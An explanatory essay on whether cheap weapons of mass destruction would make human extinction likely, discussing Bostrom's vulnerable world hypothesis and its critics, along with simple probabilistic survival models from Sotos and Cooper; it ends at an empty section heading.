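# Would cheap weapons of mass destruction make human extinction likely?

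## What it would mean for such weapons to be cheap

An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Some people who study such risks worry that weapons able to kill millions could one day become as cheap and common as consumer electronics. They argue that with so many owners, somebody would eventually use the weapons, and civilisation would almost certainly end. Versions of this argument date back to 1945. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what a writer means by "weapon", "cheap" and "end", each of which can mean several things.

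### Weapons and outcomes

The standard definition of a weapon of mass destruction comes from the United Nations' Commission for Conventional Armaments. In 1948, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs in *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), the commission listed "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons", and added any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed to the same commission a definition based only on effect. According to *Armaments*, in *Time*, his version covered any device that could do as much damage as a great natural disaster, such as an earthquake or a plague.

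Governments have since stretched the legal term. In December 2025 the US president signed an order that classified illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and its core precursors as weapons of mass destruction, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025). Fentanyl kills its users a few at a time, through many separate sales. The argument about cheap weapons concerns those that let one person or a small group kill a great many people at once, and Lindsay's wording comes closest to that.

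Extinction is the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, even one that leaves billions alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions an example in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He considers a complete and lasting halt to technological development an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. Civilisational devastation is his term for a less final outcome, at least as bad as either the death of 15 per cent of the world population or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade.

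Bostrom's thresholds are high. By his reckoning, a death toll of 15 per cent of the world's people is more than double the combined share killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The Great Depression, by the estimates he cites, cut world output by no more than about 15 per cent, and most of that loss was temporary. Still, with about eight billion people alive, an event that only just met the population threshold would kill 1.2 billion and leave 6.8 billion. Bostrom deliberately set the thresholds below extinction because he was asking when a danger becomes bad enough to justify drastic remedies such as far more surveillance. He argues that the occasional destruction of whole regions would be enough.

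Showing that cheap weapons would bring devastation may justify a strong policy without showing that extinction is likely. Readers easily lose this distinction. The British astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that the odds were no better than 50-50 that "our present civilisation on Earth" would last the century, according to a quotation from his book in the South China Morning Post. The publisher's-style abstract of Rees's *Our Final Hour* (2003) instead gives humanity a 50-50 chance of survival. That is a much stronger claim, because a civilisation can collapse and leave billions of survivors. Crispin Tickell doubted even the milder claim in his review of the book, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, because he had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense, at least once people recognise a problem.

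### Four meanings of cheap

A mobile phone is cheap to buy and takes no engineering skill to own, but the research and factories behind it cost billions. If a weapon were cheap only in this way, access would depend on whether someone with a factory chose to sell it. A weapon that people could make themselves would be harder to police.

The price of one weapon is what another copy costs a maker who already has the design and the plant, while the cost of the programme is what it takes to get both. George Orwell recognised the importance of this difference in *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945). He recalled that while the bomb was still a rumour, many people believed almost anybody could have it once physicists had split the atom. It turned out to require an industrial effort of which only three or four countries were capable. Viscount Maugham told the House of Lords that the United States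 had spent £400 million on the bomb (Hansard, 1945), and *The Nation*, in *Atom Bomb* (1945), put the combined cost of the bomb and nine days of war at $2 billion. That money paid for a system of production, and states that had one could keep adding warheads. By Bostrom's figures, the American and Soviet arsenals together reached 70,000 warheads in 1986, yet he knows of no evidence that any private group has ever owned a nuclear weapon.

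Making such a weapon also takes skill. Maugham remarked in the same debate that nobody makes an atomic bomb by mistake, since it is a most ingenious instrument. Some of the necessary knowledge can be written down, but the rest is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues rather than from written instructions. Publishing a design makes only the written part easier to obtain.

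Even when a weapon's design is publicly known, its materials can be the hardest barrier to building it. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is difficult and expensive to produce. A government that controls this material can therefore control the weapons without hiding the science or watching every physicist.

Price, required skill and access to materials can change separately, and the greatest remaining obstacle largely determines how many capable actors there are, meaning people, groups or states able to cause the harm from start to finish. Few actors can obtain a weapon that has a trivial unit price but needs a scarce ingredient. Orwell imagined a weapon "as cheap and easily manufactured as a bicycle or an alarm clock", which covers price and skill but assumes the materials are available.

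He also saw some good in cheap weapons. As a general rule, he wrote, costly weapons favour despotism, while simple ones give ordinary people a chance. An atomic bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have thrown the world back into barbarism, but it might also have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. In the terms above, barbarism would be devastation rather than extinction.

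### The argument in five steps

With the terms fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. A single use of the weapon does enormous harm. This has to be true in practice, for the kind of person who would actually use it, and not only in a designer's calculation.

2. Very many people can get it. Either all four costs fall together, or somebody sells the finished weapon freely, and governments fail to restrict it in time.

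3. A few of those people want to use it. Bostrom calls them the apocalyptic residual, the small share of people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Among the motives for smaller acts of mass destruction, such as blowing up a city, he lists hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and plain curiosity. If a billion people had the weapon and one in a million would use it, there would be a thousand users. That sum assumes that the willing are as likely as anybody else to obtain the weapon and to see the plan through.

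4. Defences do not stop them. The police fail to catch them beforehand, nothing intercepts the attack, and nothing contains the harm afterwards. What matters here is the offence-defence balance: how much it costs to cause a harm compared with what it costs to prevent or contain it. The balance also has to stay bad, because a period of vulnerability closes, in Bostrom's account, once protection becomes reasonably affordable.

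5. The damage adds up to the end of humanity. Hundreds of attackers who each destroy a city could together devastate civilisation, and Bostrom points out that they need not coordinate. Extinction takes more. The harm must reach every surviving group, however remote, and it must either spread by itself or continue while the society that supplied the weapons falls apart.

Each step matters only if the earlier ones hold, so the chance of the conclusion is a product:

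chance of extinction by this route = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅

where each q is the probability of one step, given the steps before it. Suppose that every q is 90 per cent, which most people would call very likely. The product is 59 per cent. To bring it up to 95 per cent, a fair reading of "near-certain", each step needs a probability of about 99 per cent. If the first four stand at 99 per cent and the last at 10, the product falls below 10 per cent. These numbers are illustrations and nobody's estimates, but they show why strong evidence about access or motive cannot make up for a weak link at the end.

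The steps also depend on one another, because a more destructive weapon needs fewer users. If one use could kill billions, a single user would be enough and the weapon would not have to be common, but if each use destroyed one city, hundreds of people would need both the means and the will. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. For this claim, the last step only requires the loss of 15 per cent of the population or half of world output. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

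### From Russell to MacAskill and Moorhouse

Three days after the destruction of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing *The Atomic Bomb* (1945), in which he declared that "either war or civilization must end". If both sides used atomic bombs in the next war, he expected every large city to disappear, along with the laboratories and the seats of government. Small farming communities would survive, living as people did in the Dark Ages, presumably without the resources or skill to make atomic bombs. In this scenario, the war would limit its own destruction by wiping out the industry needed to make more bombs.

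That November he told the Lords that the bomb was quite certain to become "very much cheaper to produce". He meant cheaper for states. He thought the Soviet Union and the British Empire would soon have bombs of their own, and that the danger lay in war between governments. He therefore proposed an international authority with the sole power to make the bombs and control of all uranium supplies. He wavered on whether anyone would survive. At one point he warned that "man will drop out" if nobody solved the problem of war, but near the end of the speech he spoke of "mere remnants, a few people in outlying districts".

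The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* entry describes this speech as arguably an early expression of Bostrom's idea. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's explanation that early writers framed the matter as nuclear war because they knew of no other technology that could cause an existential catastrophe. That explains why Russell did not discuss private attackers. He argued that the weapon was harmful and that defences against it were lacking, but his argument did not depend on millions of people owning it.

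In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, contrasted the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and protected information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Joy thought the newer technologies would put accidents and abuses within reach of individuals, who would need only knowledge. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

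Joy also argued that one person's act might do unlimited harm because an engineered organism or a tiny robot could copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy's example of motive was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people over 17 years. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. That reasoning assumes that knowledge is the only barrier to making such weapons. Joy asserted this assumption as a forecast, and the essay's contrast between old and new weapons does not account for tacit knowledge.

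Rees argued in *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003) that if there were "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", one irrational act or one mistake could kill everyone. Because some people are careless, this could happen even in a population where nobody wanted to commit murder.

Rees then wrote that such a situation might be too unstable ever to arise, just as nobody can build a very high house of cards. Long before any technology reached doomsday potential, he argued, millions of people would be able to cause disasters on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day. Repeated attacks of that size, and the knowledge that nobody could prevent them, might make society corrode and regress. This is a serious problem for the argument that such harm would lead to extinction. If weapons spread and strengthen gradually, the smaller catastrophes come first,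 and they may wreck the economy needed to produce a weapon capable of causing extinction, or frighten governments into acting.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) restate the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, with artificial intelligence as the cause of the falling costs. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. That would leave defences and institutions less time to adjust, which is how Rees's gradual sequence might fail. Faster progress could raise the risk of global catastrophe, including extinction, by increasing humanity's destructive power or by making people more likely to use it.

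Their clearest example of a cheap weapon is an engineered pathogen. They expect rapid progress to lower the expertise and resources needed to make one, and they think a single release could kill most people on Earth unless the world had made very substantial preparations. They compare this to the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's people. That is far above Bostrom's 15 per cent for one continent, but it did not wipe out Europe's population. Their claim about most of humanity therefore depends on engineered diseases being much worse than any natural one on record, and killing most people would still fall short of extinction.

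Other items on their list are cheap in a narrower sense. They calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person alive, at 16 cubic centimetres each, would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Each drone might cost almost nothing, but making ten billion would take an industrial programme, so the threat would come from a state or a very large organisation. The two developments they name as making such weapons more likely to be used also concern states: a missile defence that makes a nuclear first strike look safe, and a rising power that tempts its rival into war.

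MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to rise significantly and stay raised for many years, but they do not conclude that extinction is near-certain. They add that technology can also protect people. Against biological weapons, they recommend germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that track new pathogens. Bostrom calls the general strategy differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first.

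## A thought experiment: bombs made from glass, metal and a battery

The scarcity of fissile material keeps nuclear weapons out of most hands. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom asked what would have happened if a bomb had not needed any, a case he called "easy nukes". It is the simplest form of the argument about cheap weapons, because Bostrom stipulates that price, skill and materials are no obstacle and then works out what people and governments would do.

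### The discovery and the attempt to suppress it

On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech by Lord Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day. Rutherford had called the idea of drawing useful energy from nuclear reactions "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Bostrom keeps this history but imagines that anybody can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, which is impossible in reality.

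Szilard sees the danger and wants to keep the discovery secret. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, but telling them would spread the secret. (The real Szilard persuaded some physicists to hold back their work on fission, but others refused.) Meanwhile, physics advances until any inventive science student could work out the method.

In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard recruits Einstein and the two write to President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. The real government responded by building the bomb, but the imagined one tries to suppress the knowledge by banning nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. It has to defend the ban against legal and political challenges without explaining its purpose. Universities close their physics departments and dismiss their staff and students, who wonder what the secret could be. Some of them work it out, a few of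 those tell friends to show off what they know, and someone who thinks the ban is wrong publishes the secret.

That last step has a real precedent. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, because the article's author, Howard Morland, believed that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from scrutiny. Bostrom argues that when many people can each take a step alone, somebody almost certainly will. If n people know a secret and each has an independent chance p of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 500 people and a 1 per cent chance each, that is more than 99 per cent. Perfect secrecy in America would not have been enough, since scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 with the help of spies,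 and Bostrom thinks it would have needed only another year or two without them.

Once people know how to make the bomb, the government can only restrict the ingredients. It could not ban metal, because no modern society can do without it. It could ban glass and confiscate window panes, but broken pieces would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time, and people would hide batteries before the police came for them. Bostrom thinks governments would probably find the political will for such measures only after nuclear explosions in a few cities.

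He gives the story two endings. In the optimistic one, attackers destroy many cities and the survivors abandon others. People live without electricity or glass. Police immediately execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials, and the state enforces the rules with paid informants, raids on private homes and constant digital monitoring. In the pessimistic ending, law and order break down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, which bring famine and disease. The fighting may stop only when society is too poor to put a bomb together from scrap. Survivors would still pass on the knowledge, and the danger would return if people relearned how to make sheet glass and electric generators.

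Even the pessimistic ending leaves survivors, and the war ends on its own, much as Russell in 1945 expected an atomic war to end. A cycle in which every recovery led to another collapse could still count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost its potential. Bostrom tells the story to show what would happen if such weapons were cheap and easy to make, but it is not evidence that they are possible.

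It is hard to judge how lucky people were that real nuclear bombs are difficult to make. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares the cost of a bomb's energy with the cost of developing the bomb. The energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity, while the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money. The expense had little to do with the energy, so nobody could have predicted from the energy alone that a bomb would need a vast industrial programme.

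### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but an invention can't be undone once it is made. Nuclear weapons were grey rather than black because they turned out to be hard to make.

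The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, devastation becomes extremely likely at some point if technology keeps developing and humanity does not move far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

He defines that condition by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. Even well-run countries fail to prevent every murder. Second, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

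Bostrom stresses that civilisation would not be doomed even in a vulnerable world, since it could still leave the default condition. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and offers it mainly as a way of thinking about technology policy.

The hypothesis could also be true even if no cheap weapon of mass destruction ever appeared, because it covers several types of vulnerability. Easy nukes belong to what Bostrom calls Type-1, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. His other types do not need widespread access to such a technology. In one, a few powerful states have strong reasons to strike first. In another, billions of people each do a little damage, as with a much worse version of global warming. In a third, an experiment accidentally causes devastation.

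### Easy to use or very destructive

A Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to cause an incident and how much harm the incident does. Bostrom varies both factors in three further scenarios.

In the extreme version, "very easy nukes", anybody, however incompetent, can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. Bostrom has no doubt that this would be a civilisational vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. He thinks this might not be a civilisational vulnerability, because the great majority of cities could escape destruction, although a well-funded terrorist organisation would become much more dangerous.

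"Moderately easy bio-doom" requires the same team and the same year of work as the previous scenario, but produces a biological agent that could kill billions after one release. One successful group could be enough to destroy civilisation, and Bostrom expects that this would probably happen within a few years under the default condition. He reaches the opposite verdict only because each success does far more harm.

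A short formula captures the trade-off for the population half of Bostrom's threshold:

successes needed = 15 per cent of the world population ÷ deaths per success

The United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025) puts the world population at 8.2 billion, so 15 per cent is 1.23 billion people. Reaching that threshold would take 1,230 successes at a million deaths each, 123 at ten million, or two at a billion.

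Bostrom suspects that at least one in a million people would carry out such an attack whatever the punishment. One in a million is 8,200 people. If each successful attack killed a million, 15 per cent of these people would have to succeed for deaths to reach the threshold of 1.23 billion. If each killed 100,000, reaching it would take 12,300 successful attacks, more than the number of willing people, so some would have to succeed more than once.

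One in a million is a judgement about plausibility, not a measurement. Real attacks by terrorists and lone offenders are better evidence of how many people would do such a thing. The figure could also rise during the crisis, as Bostrom expects an act of this kind to attract more people once somebody has done it and everyone knows it is possible.

Bostrom argues that reducing the already small number of people willing to cause mass destruction would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be, so it is unclear whether devastation would take one attacker, a hundred or ten thousand. He suggests treating each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would prevent devastation only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty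 covers three to six orders of magnitude, halving the number prevents 5 to 10 per cent of disasters, which matches Bostrom's range. The result depends on his assumption about orders of magnitude. If experts knew that a weapon needed about as many attackers as there were willing people, a modest reduction could be enough to prevent devastation.

### Why the sum does not reach extinction

In the one-in-a-million example, 8,200 attackers would have to kill a million people each to kill all 8.2 billion. They could do that only if every attacker could find another million people living close together.

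The United Nations counts 33 cities of more than ten million people, 49 of five to ten million and 429 of one to five million. Together these 511 cities hold 22.3 per cent of humanity, or about 1.8 billion people. So even the 1,230 attacks that reach Bostrom's threshold would have to kill two-thirds of the people in these cities, and further attacks would have much smaller targets.

| Size of city | Number of cities | Share of world population | Average population |
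|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 million | 33 | 7.6% | 19 million |
| 5 to 10 million | 49 | 4.0% | 6.7 million |
| 1 to 5 million | 429 | 10.7% | 2 million |
| 250,000 to 1 million | 1,822 | 10.2% | 460,000 |
| 50,000 to 250,000 | 9,807 | 12.2% | 100,000 |

Under the assumptions most favourable to the naive sum, all 8,200 people succeed, each kills everyone in one city, and they coordinate to hit the largest cities first without hitting any twice. They would reach the 15 per cent threshold after at most about 220 cities, which fits Bostrom's estimate that hundreds of attackers would be enough to reach it. In total, they would kill between 40 and 45 per cent of humanity, leaving more than four and a half billion people alive, most of them in towns and the countryside.

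Real attackers would kill fewer people than this calculation assumes. Bostrom's attackers do not coordinate, so many would strike the same famous places, and one bomb might not destroy a city of 19 million. People would also leave the cities after the first explosions, as they do in his story, so later attacks would kill fewer people. But the calculation counts only direct deaths. Fallout, famine, disease and the loss of trade could kill many more people, and an economy might lose half its output well before 15 per cent of the population had died. These indirect effects make devastation easier to reach, but to cause extinction they would have to kill billions of survivors spread over every inhabited region, including the fifth of humanity that lives in rural areas.

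Bostrom does not claim that cheap weapons of mass destruction would make extinction likely. His main hypothesis concerns devastation. He defines a stronger "existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that at some level of technology an existential catastrophe happens by default, but he sets it aside. When discussing uncertainty, he does suggest that a technology that let an average person kill at least a million people might be roughly as likely to let that person kill everyone as to stop at one million, ten million, a hundred million or a billion. This spreads probability across these outcomes in the absence of evidence. It also assumes a very different kind of weapon from the bombs in the thought experiment, because all of the extra harm comes from a single use rather than from the number of attackers.

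### Can anyone look into the urn?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor. He argues that inventions do not arrive like balls drawn at random, though that picture may suit a philosophical thought experiment. Engineers develop, test and improve each technology in steps, and can usually explain each step in terms of technologies that already exist. Researchers should therefore be able to map technologies, including ones that nobody has built yet, much like the "tech tree" in a strategy video game. They could use the map to find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn.

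Ćirković compares mapping the space of technologies to repairing a car. A driver who knows nothing about engines might despair at the tens of thousands of parts, but a mechanic needs only a rough picture of what each group of parts does and which tend to fail. He points to existing methods such as patent analysis, structured surveys of experts and exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows before anybody can build it. He replies to a critic who says the space is too complex to map that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, as when Orville Wright said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris.

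The record behind that reply also counts against it, because it shows that leading experts are poor at predicting where their own field is going. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", so a map of future technologies based on his view would have left out the atomic bomb.

Bostrom also amends the urn metaphor himself, which gives him a better answer than the original suggests. Ćirković acknowledges in a note that he departs mildly from the metaphor. In Bostrom's amended version, the balls have textures that give some clue to their colour. Elastic bands tie some balls together, so pulling out one brings others with it. The urn is shaped like a tube, because some inventions have to come before others. Bostrom also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors reaching in for gold, glory and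 citations.

The main difficulty for Ćirković's proposal is the number of people who could use a dangerous technology. In the easy nukes story, Szilard effectively has a perfect map because he knows exactly which technology is the black ball, but this does not help him, since other people can develop that technology too. Bostrom adds that risk assessment lowers risk only if it leads to some other measure, and that it can raise risk by spreading dangerous information. A detailed map of possible catastrophes would also be useful to people who want to cause one.

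Mapping would be most useful in the moderately easy cases, where making a weapon still takes a team, a year and some special equipment, because an early warning would give governments time to control the equipment or prepare a defence. Ćirković also has a point that the condition "technological development continues" is ambiguous, because the result depends on the direction development takes. But to keep every laboratory away from one branch of technology, governments would need much stronger coordination than they have now. Such coordination would itself be a departure from the default condition, so the proposal works within Bostrom's framework. Ćirković presents it as an addition to Bostrom's policies more than a criticism of them.

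His other proposal is named after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose suffering in China's Cultural Revolution turns her against humanity. He wants policies that keep totalitarian movements from producing such people. Bostrom's calculation about halving the residual suggests that this would improve safety less than one might hope, though Ćirković is right that the group's membership is not fixed.

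### The friendly world

Nielsen proposes a rival to Bostrom's hypothesis. In the "friendly world", it is extremely unlikely that humanity will ever acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if the default condition persists. He preferred this definition to a plain denial of Bostrom's claim because it is interesting in its own right. There is a continuum between the two hypotheses. For example, a world with a 40 per cent chance of someday discovering such capabilities would be neither vulnerable nor friendly.

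The two definitions also differ in outcome, since Bostrom's threshold is devastation and Nielsen writes of civilisation being "extinguished". Both hypotheses could therefore be true at once, because cheap weapons might repeatedly kill a sixth of humanity without ever ending civilisation. The arithmetic of cities suggests that easy nukes might do something like this if society held together.

The best evidence for a friendly world is that people have invented an enormous number of things, and none has destroyed the civilisation that produced it. Nielsen believed in something like the friendly world for most of his life, and concluded that societies should pursue science aggressively and ban only particular harmful products, such as leaded petrol and asbestos. He now doubts it. He points out that even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult for most of history, so a long record of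 survival is weak evidence about a period when it is no longer so difficult.

Having escaped disaster so far is weak evidence that future inventions will be safe. Suppose that each major invention had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a black ball, independently of the others. After 10,000 inventions, the chance of having escaped would be about 37 per cent, so our escape would be unsurprising. Yet the next 10,000 inventions would carry a 63 per cent chance of disaster. However, this calculation treats inventions as random draws, an assumption Ćirković rejects. If people can foresee some of the black balls, the future could be safer than the calculation implies.

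One possible argument that the world is friendly is that any truly easy catastrophe would already have happened by accident. Nielsen partly accepts this, but natural processes are undirected and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. Somebody who understood the science could look for the dangerous ones on purpose. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Its inhabitants would think a world-consuming blaze absurd until they learned enough chemistry to start one. Nielsen made only basic checks on whether the chemistry would work, so the planet illustrates how a danger could stay hidden and is not evidence that Earth has one.

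He also argues that the danger of a technology depends on the society around it. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a society that has flame-resistant materials, fire brigades and building laws. A weapon that would devastate one society might therefore be manageable in another, partly because of what its people have already built.

Nielsen doubts that anyone could test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern every technology people might ever invent. Somebody could try to refute the friendly world hypothesis by inventing a cheap device that wiped everyone out, but even that would not show the catastrophe was near-inevitable.

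## Two mathematical models of a world where many people could end civilisation

If a known number of people could already use a weapon able to end civilisation, how long would civilisation last? This question is narrower than Bostrom's or Nielsen's, and easier to answer. Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, worked it out for engineered diseases with a short formula. The mathematician Joshua Cooper (2013) had already modelled the same danger differently in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*.

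Both papers address the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where everybody was. Both papers propose that civilisations learn biotechnology and then destroy themselves with it. Their calculations also apply to Earth.

### The survival formula

Sotos uses two numbers. E is the number of capable actors, and P is the chance that any one of them causes the catastrophe in a given year. The chance that a particular actor gets through the year without doing so is 1 − P. If the actors behave independently, the chance that none of them does it in one year is (1 − P) multiplied by itself E times. Over y years:

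chance of surviving to year y = (1 − P)^(E × y)

This is the same reasoning as in the easy nukes story, where a secret known to 500 people was almost sure to leak. The median survival time is the point at which the chance of survival has dropped to a half. When P is small, it is roughly:

median survival time = 0.7 ÷ (E × P)

The 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693), rounded up. The average survival time is longer, at 1 ÷ (E × P), because a few civilisations last a very long time.

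| Capable actors (E) | Yearly chance for each (P) | Median survival time | Chance of catastrophe within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00035 | about 1,000 years | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 690 years | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 0.7 years | over 99.9% |

The top row could describe two governments with large nuclear arsenals. The middle row has 5,000 times as many actors, but each is 3,500 times less likely to act, so the two worlds are about equally dangerous. A median of 690 years means a risk of about one in 1,000 every year. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural hazards pose a risk to humanity's existence of less than one in 870,000 a year.

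The bottom row has fewer actors than the middle one, and half of its worlds would be gone in about eight months. Its rate of one in 1,000 a year is high for a person deliberately ending civilisation, but less far-fetched for accidents. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines that 500 people out of ten billion have a "doomsday button", and that each has a 1 per cent chance of pushing it by mistake in any decade. Civilisation would then have a 99 per cent chance of collapsing within the decade. In the formula, P is about one in 1,000 and the median survival time is 1.4 years. Torres adds that good character seems unrelated to avoiding mistakes, so keeping malicious people away from the button would not reduce this risk.

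Since only the product of E and P matters, halving either number doubles the median survival time. How much this reduces the risk over a fixed period depends on how high the risk is to begin with. In the middle row, the risk over a century is 9.5 per cent, and halving E or P would cut it to 4.9 per cent. In the bottom row, halving either number would only raise the median survival time from eight months to sixteen, and civilisation would still almost certainly end within the century, which agrees with Bostrom's argument that halving the number of willing people would help surprisingly little.

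The formula works for any kind of harm, as long as E and P refer to the same one. Sotos applies it to the end of a technical civilisation, which may leave many people alive. For extinction, both numbers should be smaller, because fewer people could kill everyone and fewer would want to. Torres points out that the Irish Republican Army needed a surviving Northern Ireland to reclaim, and that some eco-anarchists, such as Kaczynski, want civilisation to collapse but don't want humanity to die out. The formula also allows no recovery after the first catastrophe. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models a civilisation that collapses and recovers repeatedly, and may spend much of its existence dormant.

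### Counting the people who could do it

To apply the formula to Earth, Sotos estimated E by counting the scientists who had written papers in relevant fields, using PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Even with values of P that he considered optimistic, the median survival time was decades to centuries.

Optimism about P does not help much when E is so large. If a million people could end civilisation and each had a one in a billion chance of doing so per year, the median time until its end would be about 700 years. At one in 100 million, it would be about 70 years. Nobody can observe probabilities that small directly, because nobody has ever ended civilisation.

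E is the weaker number, though. Being an author of a paper shows that someone has some relevant training, or at least worked with people who did. An author may have run the statistics, looked after the patients or supplied the samples. Scientists who use genetic techniques every day may know nothing about dangerous microbes, and those who do may each have mastered only one of the many stages required. Co-authors often have the necessary skills only as a team. To count as capable actors, they would also need the materials, a place to work and a way to avoid discovery from start to finish.

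The number of authors is therefore an upper limit on the number of capable people, though a loose one, because it misses people in companies and secret state programmes who never publish. If only one author in 10,000 were capable, a million authors would include 100 capable people, and the median survival time would be 10,000 times longer than the author count implies. E may even be zero. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, assumes that nobody can yet engineer a pathogen that would cause human extinction. If E is zero, survival is certain under the formula for any value of P.

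The estimate does capture a trend. If the number of capable actors grows, the danger can build up much faster than it would with a fixed E. Suppose the world starts in the middle row of the table, with a yearly risk of one in 1,000. If E then doubles every ten years, the median survival time is about 56 years, compared with 690 if E stays fixed. How quickly authors become capable actors depends on tacit knowledge and tools, so it can't be worked out from an index of papers.

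### When the attackers die too

Cooper argues that every species that reaches its space-faring age will soon learn to manipulate its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself when one individual designs a pathogen that kills everybody. His numerical model uses a less lethal weapon. Each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of launching an attack that kills half of everyone alive, and extinction takes 8,000 years on average.

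That is a surprisingly long time, because ten billion people with those odds would launch 1,000 attacks a year. Under Sotos's formula, in which one attack is enough to end civilisation, such a world would last nine hours on average. It lasts longer in Cooper's model because an attack also kills half of the people who might have launched the next one.

A rough calculation shows how the feedback works. It assumes that each attack instantly kills half the population, which no real disease would do, and it ignores births for now. The first attack comes after about nine hours. With five billion people left, the next comes 18 hours later, and the wait keeps doubling. Ten attacks take about a year and leave just under ten million people. Fifteen take about 33 years and leave some 300,000.

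At that size, births start to matter. A population of 290,000 would suffer an attack about every 35 years. If it grew by 2 per cent a year, close to the fastest the world's population has grown, it would also double every 35 years. Each attack would undo one doubling, and the population would hover around that level. With growth of 1 per cent the balance would be nearer 140,000, and with no growth there would be no balance.

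The remnant would die out only if, by chance, several attacks came close together, and each attack would make the next less likely. A group reduced to 10,000 people would face another attack after 1,000 years on average, but at 2 per cent annual growth it would be back at 290,000 in about 170 years.

In the model, the first attack comes on the first day and kills five billion people, more than three times Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent for devastation. Extinction comes thousands of years later, even though every living person is a potential attacker and no one defends against attacks.

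Extinction would probably take longer still if P fell after a disaster. The model keeps P constant, so a member of a remnant of 300,000 is as likely to produce an engineered disease as somebody in a society of ten billion, with its laboratories, suppliers and universities. Russell expected atomic war to wipe out the industry needed to make more bombs, and the same would apply to engineered diseases. But the model leaves out other dangers to small, scattered groups, such as famine, and neither model contains the evidence needed to judge whether survivors could recover.

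### Independence, success and defence

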